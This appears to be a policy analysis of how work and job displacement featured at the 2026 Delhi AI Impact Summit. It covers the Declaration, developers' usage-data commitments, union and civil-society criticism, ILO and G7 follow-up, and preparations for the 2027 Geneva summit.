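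The foreign ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN body. Press counts were lower. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, gave 88 countries and organisations, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU. The ministry's list includes China and Russia, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris.

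*Organiser* credits this breadth to the shift from potential harms to potential benefits. The drafting must have helped too, since the Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and contains almost no commitments that a government could break. Neither Washington nor London had publicly cited the labour passages as a reason for not signing in Paris, so the removal of "social dialogue" may not be what brought them back.

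The Delhi text also contained no references to AI safety, down from 15 in the Bletchley text and six in the Paris text, according to a count by Singh and colleagues. As in Paris, labour did not gain the space that safety lost, and investment received much more attention. The Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and Nolan reported that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

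### The session of 17 February

The most substantial discussion of job loss was in a second-day session called "Global Dialogue on AI Usage – Data for Labour Market Resilience". Live News Goa's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* carries the official account, which quotes six speakers. One of them, Bharat Chandar, a researcher at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, said that employment of young workers had fallen significantly in jobs more exposed to AI, but that studies of firms that had adopted AI showed mixed effects.

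The two findings use different measures. A job is "exposed" if AI could in principle do many of its tasks, whether or not the employer uses it. If AI were the main reason young people were losing these jobs, the losses should be clearest at firms that had adopted it, but the evidence from those firms is unclear so far. Employers may be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do, or something else may be reducing employment in the same occupations. Chandar wanted better data on executives' expectations, firms' use of AI and productivity to tell how AI was affecting hiring.

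India has a particular stake in the answer because so many Indians are at the age of looking for a first job. But Hector de Revoire of Microsoft pointed out that most of the evidence comes from a few countries, above all the United States. For many emerging economies the data do not exist. Shamika Ravi, an economic adviser to the Indian prime minister, said that Indian firms were among the quickest to adopt AI but that researchers were still measuring the effects on productivity. She expected AI to be used in health, education and services, where poor connections to remote places had long held back results. That is a reasonable hope for patients and pupils, but it leaves open whether IT companies will hire graduates.

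Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that governments should plan for several possible futures rather than wait for perfect data, because by then it might be too late to support workers through a difficult transition. The official summary of the session took a similar position and called for stronger social protection alongside reskilling.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, had said most directly that preparing for AI "requires more than reskilling and upskilling" and also demands strong social protection systems. Kenya has a very young population but ageing workers in important sectors such as farming, and he wanted policy to protect both generations while supporting innovation. A course takes weeks or months, and someone with no savings or unemployment benefit cannot stop earning to attend it. A course is also of little use to a 60-year-old farmer who will not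 change occupation. Even people who think skills should come first therefore have reason to accept Thigo's argument, because without income support those who most need training are the least able to take it. Kenya endorsed the Declaration two days later, but the text does not mention social protection.

### What the AI companies agreed to publish

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises from AI developers. Under the first, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), companies would provide "anonymized and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, to support policy on "jobs, skills, and economic transformation". The second concerns testing AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. Delhi was the first summit at which leading developers jointly promised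 governments evidence about jobs.

Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 companies and projects: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and India's Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. None of the 11 is a Chinese developer, although one Chinese developer had signed the commitments in Seoul.

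The companies are to publish their findings by the next summit. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through established channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary system that grew out of the G7. Sumit Kumar (2026) adds in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that they promised statistics, which they may release themselves or through international collaborations. Vaishnaw mentioned no penalty or outside auditor and did not specify which figures a company must include, so a developer could presumably keep the promise by publishing a single favourable report.

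Still, the data could fill part of the geographical gap that de Revoire described, because developers can see how people use their products in Lagos as well as in Los Angeles. If more Indian firms began using AI to answer customer calls, the change might appear in developers' records before it appeared in any labour survey. In Paris, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked governments to measure AI's economic effects, and his company has now promised to supply some of the data.

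Usage data alone cannot show how AI affects employment, however. A developer knows that a customer used its model to write code, but not whether that customer then hired fewer graduates. The commitment mostly addresses one of the three things Chandar asked for, firms' use of AI. To learn about employment, someone would have to link the developers' figures to payroll or tax records, which governments and employers hold. The developers also sell the technology whose effects they are to describe, which is a good reason to give independent researchers access to more than the published totals.

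### Displacement, informal work and data labellers

Three days after the summit closed, the research organisation Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) wrote in *India AI Summit* (2026) that displacement in the formal and informal economies and poor conditions in data supply chains were "either marginal or absent" from more than 500 sessions. Displacement was not absent. It was discussed at the session of 17 February, and at a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *AI for Social Empowerment*, labour researchers and people from the technology industry discussed how to protect workers. "Marginal" seems fair, since these were a few sessions among more than 500 and nothing from them appears in the Declaration.

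IHRB argued that discussion of automation and reskilling had concentrated on white-collar professions, while informal workers, the backbone of labour markets in developing countries, have very little access to formal retraining. This point is central to the development case. India would reply that this lack of access is exactly why it wanted to expand vocational training and AI literacy, but reaching so many workers is difficult. The largest training pledge The Asia Group lists is Microsoft's, to teach AI skills to 20 million Indian workers by 2028. India's labour force is well over 500 million, so even if Microsoft succeeds, more than nine in ten workers will need to learn some other way.

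Gig workers have a different problem. IHRB noted that platforms manage them by algorithm and may suddenly "deactivate" them. A lesson in AI literacy does not help a courier who already knows how to use the app. Advocates want a ban on the worst practices, such as exploitative wage-setting by algorithm. The organisers could say that such rules belong in national law or at the ILO, much as Britain had said of mass automation in 2023. That answer is reasonable for a two-day leaders' meeting, but less convincing for a five-day summit whose programme included drones and film-making.

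In January, before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in the AI Now Institute's *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that workers in the Global South moderate content, label data and sometimes even pose as AI. They thought governments there were advertising their populations to AI companies as a route to scale, with little openness about who would bear the costs and who would capture the value. They also warned that voluntary regimes can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before.

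The best reply, made in Carnegie India's essays, is that developing countries had little influence over the earlier summits, and that a host that wants them to produce AI as well as consume it has to start with access to computing power, data and skills. India could also defend the voluntary promises by saying that a stricter text would have had far fewer than 92 endorsers. Both are good arguments, but neither deals with the labellers. That omission is harder to defend because, under the second Delhi commitment, companies and governments are to develop new datasets to test AI in under-represented languages, which will require people to record, translate and label. Vaishnaw said nothing about these workers' pay or conditions when he announced the commitment. Employers in Paris had at least promised to require their AI suppliers to pay living wages.

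### Whether unions had a role

Unions do not seem to have had a formal role in Delhi. The human capital group prepared for the summit at a two-day meeting in Guwahati in early January. The Press Information Bureau (2026) described the participants as senior policymakers, academic leaders, industry experts and practitioners. A union official might have attended as a "practitioner", but the French had named unions as members of their equivalent group. The six speakers quoted from the session of 17 February came from governments, universities, Microsoft and OpenAI, and none represented workers.

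Other groups also complained of exclusion. Amnesty International's *Global/India* called strong engagement with civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the 2023 open letter, wrote in the Deccan Herald that the main day's programme left no time for dialogue or dissent. She wanted people to have the option of refusing AI, including at work. Attendance was enormous, but visiting the exhibition hall gave people no influence over the wording of the declaration.

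In March, three weeks after the summit, Indian affiliates of IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, met in New Delhi to discuss Indian industrial policy, not the summit. IndustriALL's *Indian unions unite around organizing and Just Transition* (2026) reports that they saw AI widening skill gaps and threatening livelihoods, and that dialogue between unions, employers and the government was declining. The unions wanted to intervene so that AI benefited workers as well as companies, but they did not propose to stop it.

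Atle Høie, IndustriALL's general secretary, told the meeting that nearly 93% of the world's workers are not organised. The Indian government could use this figure to argue that unions speak for a small part of the workforce, but Høie concluded that unions must recruit many more workers, including informal ones. Low membership limits whom a union can claim to represent, but it would be an odd reason to consult no unions, especially as the AI developers on stage with the prime minister did not represent any workers either.

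## What came of the promises on work, and what is planned for Geneva in 2027

The employers' pledge from Paris promised indicators by September 2025 and company self-assessments at the 2026 G7 summit in France. Neither seems to be public, as web searches in English and French turn up no list of indicators and no collective result. The G7 labour ministers (2026), who met the week before the leaders' summit at Évian, did not mention the pledge in their communiqué. Companies may still have reported something at Évian, but employees cannot use it to hold their employers to account if it is not public.

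### The Paris promises a year on

The French Labour Ministry had a good opportunity to report progress at its anniversary conference on 11 February 2026, five days before the Delhi summit opened. The programme, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (Ministères sociaux, 2026), lists an hour in which ten speakers, mostly from companies and business networks, were to describe responsible uses of AI. They included Schneider Electric, the electricity company EDF, a small biscuit maker and Impact AI, the association whose members had signed the pledge. The programme mentions neither the pledge nor its indicators, and companies that volunteer to present their own good practice are unlikely to describe promises they have not kept.

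Seven union speakers and three from employers' bodies shared two hours, or 12 minutes each, about twice the 2025 allowance. At least one union, the French confederation Force Ouvrière, left impatient. In the headline of a press release the next day, *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, it asked whether action would come at last. It repeated its demand for a French law and an EU directive to regulate AI strictly in the workplace.

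Existing measures could have supplied part of the missing list of indicators. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a report from the Quebec research centre CIRANO, compared the pledge with the standards companies already use for sustainability reports. It found matching indicators on working conditions, social dialogue, health and safety, training and personal data, but critical gaps on AI itself. For example, a firm might already publish its training hours but not how many employees its software rates. The centre proposed a Franco-Canadian forum to develop voluntary indicators.

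Outsiders can also compare companies without waiting for the signatories. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* says that UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation studied public disclosures and survey responses from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and found uneven protections for workers. The study was not limited to signatories, so it does not test the pledge.

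The network of observatories has made more visible progress. An ILO official presented its first year at the anniversary conference, and speakers from Germany, the UK, Italy, Brazil and France reported on their countries' work. At least these five countries are taking part, though the list of speakers doesn't establish the full membership. The branch for research labs is better documented. Kumar names its five founding members: LaborIA in France, the Institute for the Future of Work in Britain, Obvia in Quebec, an AI institute under Brazil's science ministry, and a lab at NASK, a Polish national research institute. None is in Asia or Africa, so the labs will only slowly fill the gap in evidence from emerging economies.

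Kumar wrote the labs' first annual report, which came out in January 2026. It reviews research since 2021, surveys the five labs about their interests, and sets out a plan for future work. Kumar found that studies of employees mostly examine individuals at a single moment, and so reveal little about how people's responses to AI change over time or depend on who holds power in a workplace. The report is a useful guide to what to study next, but it does not yet provide the evidence that governments in Paris hoped for. The labs had begun working together in February 2024, a year before the summit, so the summit gave an existing project a home and probably a larger audience.

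### What the AI companies have released since Delhi

The developers who promised in Delhi to publish statistics on how people use AI have until the Geneva summit to do so. As of early December 2026, none seems to have released figures under the name of the Delhi commitments. Some developers, Anthropic among them, already published usage statistics before Delhi, so another report in the same series would not show that the commitment had changed anything.

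Businesses in Britain have since made a similar commitment. Under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), published in June, they agreed to share aggregated data on their adoption of AI with the government's AI Economics Institute, to help officials understand the effects on productivity and workers. The agreement is separate from the Delhi commitments and more promising in one respect, because employers know whom they hired after adopting AI. But the businesses promised the data to the government, and independent researchers may never see it.

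In October, researchers in Europe were still asking for access to AI companies' usage data. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) reported on a Brussels workshop whose participants chose four signals to watch: vacancies for junior staff, exposure to AI and its adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of national income. Goodger and Wierzbicka wrote that AI companies hold the reliable usage figures, and they wanted the EU to require companies to give researchers access. They also noted that total employment figures showed little immediate displacement. Of the four signals, a developer's records could directly reveal only adoption by occupation.

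### Labour in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at Bletchley, has covered labour in every edition. The interim version of May 2024 listed it among six "systemic" risks, alongside others such as market concentration and privacy. It said that AI might automate a very wide range of tasks, but that many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses partly or even completely. The first full edition, in January 2025, again listed labour among six systemic risks and warned that disruption could be severe if AI agents learned to complete longer sequences of tasks without supervision.

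The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, gave labour more prominence than the previous edition by cutting the list of systemic risks to two, labour and human autonomy. It reported no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for people early in their careers in certain exposed occupations. It gave much more space to misuse and malfunctions. Governments, which had commissioned the report, received it a few weeks before they endorsed a Declaration in Delhi that gave labour less prominence than earlier summit texts and did not mention jobs.

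### Did the specialist bodies do better?

When Britain left mass automation out of the first summit, it argued that existing international processes were a better place to address it. The ILO has since provided the best support for that argument. Governments, employers and unions met at its Geneva headquarters from 13 to 17 April 2026 to discuss AI in manufacturing, and agreed that employers should inform, involve and consult workers in good time before introducing AI systems likely to affect them. IndustriALL's *ILO puts decent work at the centre of AI in manufacturing* (2026) lists other conclusions on social protection for all types of workers, stronger labour inspection, data protection, and training as a responsibility shared by governments, employers and workers.

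IndustriALL, the union federation, had asked for the meeting and has reason to present the result as a success. Even so, the conclusions go well beyond anything governments have endorsed at a summit, where they have never called for employers to consult workers about AI. But the conclusions cover only manufacturing, which the British officials' studies in 2023 had found to be among the sectors least exposed to AI. They are also guidance that no employer has to follow, and the ILO's Governing Body was still due to consider them in November 2026.

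A convention on platform work would be stronger, because it would bind the countries that ratify it, though only those countries, and ratification can take years. The ITUC had asked for one in Paris. In June 2025 delegates to the ILO's annual conference decided that the new standards should include a convention, and they were due to vote on a final text a year later. The outcome of that vote still has to be checked against the ILO's record. The convention would also cover only platform workers, such as couriers, so it would not help an accountant whose employer monitors her with software.

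There is less evidence of progress at the OECD. In the preamble to the Paris pledge, as published by the French Ministry of Labour, companies looked forward to an OECD Recommendation on AI in the labour market, which governments were to adopt at a ministerial meeting in 2025. In June 2026 the G7 labour ministers named the earlier texts they were building on and gave the OECD a new task, but they did not cite such a recommendation. This suggests that it was late or that governments had dropped it, though it does not prove either. OECD recommendations carry political weight but are not legally binding.

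The new task is to host a "G7 AI Training Hub", an online overview of public and private training programmes in the member countries. It is the only new measure on AI in the ministers' communiqué. The ministers wrote that they wanted to give workers access to training to expand the use of AI at work. They mentioned job displacement once, as a result of unfair foreign competition, and did not link it to AI. Yet union representatives attended the meeting, and the French minister who chaired it, Jean-Pierre Farandou, told reporters that the ministers had discussed AI a great deal, according to La Télé's *G7 : les ministres du travail avancent sur l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also said they had failed to agree on extreme heat at work and on recruiting migrant workers, because of President Trump's views. Training was easier to agree on, as it had been in Seoul and Delhi.

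The G7 had been more ambitious in 2024, when it adopted an action plan for a "human-centred" use of AI at work. The 2025 follow-up, a *Compendium of best practices* that the OECD prepared with the ILO, describes measures that the countries themselves reported in a questionnaire. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), an outside assessment by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, examined the leaders' promise to ensure that AI fostered inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. It gave Canada full marks and France, which had just run the Paris summit's work track, only partial marks. A poor mark has no legal consequences, but no signatory of the Paris pledge has faced even that much scrutiny over it.

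Britain was therefore right that a specialist body could write better rules on work, at least if that body was the ILO. That is no reason for summits to drop the subject, because frontier AI developers do not negotiate at the ILO as a group, and they made their promise about usage data at a summit. A summit can also bring the subject to heads of government, who can then instruct their labour ministers to ratify a convention.

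### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither work nor unions appear on the page. Guests are to come from governments, international organisations, universities, the private sector and civil society, much the same categories as in Seoul.

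Unlike in 2023, labour has not been deliberately excluded. "Prosperity for all" could cover wages, "responsible use" could cover algorithmic management, and BAKOM describes the framework as open to new developments. The economics ministry, which handles Swiss labour policy, is helping with the preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work, and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda.

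People consulted in Switzerland did raise the subject of work. In April 2026, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarised a roundtable of 42 people, with two Swiss ambassadors among the moderators, and 52 substantive written submissions. Roundtable participants considered the future of work and labour market disruption important but "still relatively immature" as policy areas. After three years of summits, governments are partly responsible for that immaturity. In several of the written submissions, respondents were more insistent, arguing that AI's effect on law, finance and consulting was central to the Swiss economy and should be a main theme.

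The recommendations are less clear. The organisers' five proposed priority areas do not include work. Further down the list, they recommended treating workforce transition as a theme across several workstreams and making changes in knowledge work "a visible Summit theme". A theme spread across several workstreams can easily end up with nobody responsible for it. Amazon's cloud division and the chipmaker Nvidia each had a representative at the roundtable, but the list of participants includes no union. The organisers also recommended having a way to track results in place before the summit, which would have been useful for the Paris pledge.

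Other preparations have mostly concerned different subjects. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that in July the Swiss minister responsible, Albert Rösti, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats to recognise. An official preparatory event in November, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), dealt with dependence on American and Chinese technology. Training came up again at a forum in September, where the association Digitalswitzerland presented first plans for a campaign to promote AI skills, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

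There is also pressure to return to the concerns of Bletchley. Andrey (2026), a Green member of the Swiss parliament, called in the column *Parldigi direkt* for an international basis for handling extreme risks, similar to what exists for nuclear energy and large banks, and for independent testing of models. He wrote that AI systems were becoming more powerful within weeks and months. He did not mention jobs, although the same speed would leave workers less time to retrain.

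Unions may find it easier to take part outside the main programme. The summit will run alongside AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's yearly event, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. AI for Good has already hosted a webinar that followed up the Paris and Delhi summits, UN Web TV's *AI and the world of work*. Its intended participants included workers' and employers' organisations. The ILO also has its headquarters in Geneva. Jobs could still reach the main programme regardless of the Swiss priorities, because the developers' statistics from the Delhi commitments are due by the time the summit opens.
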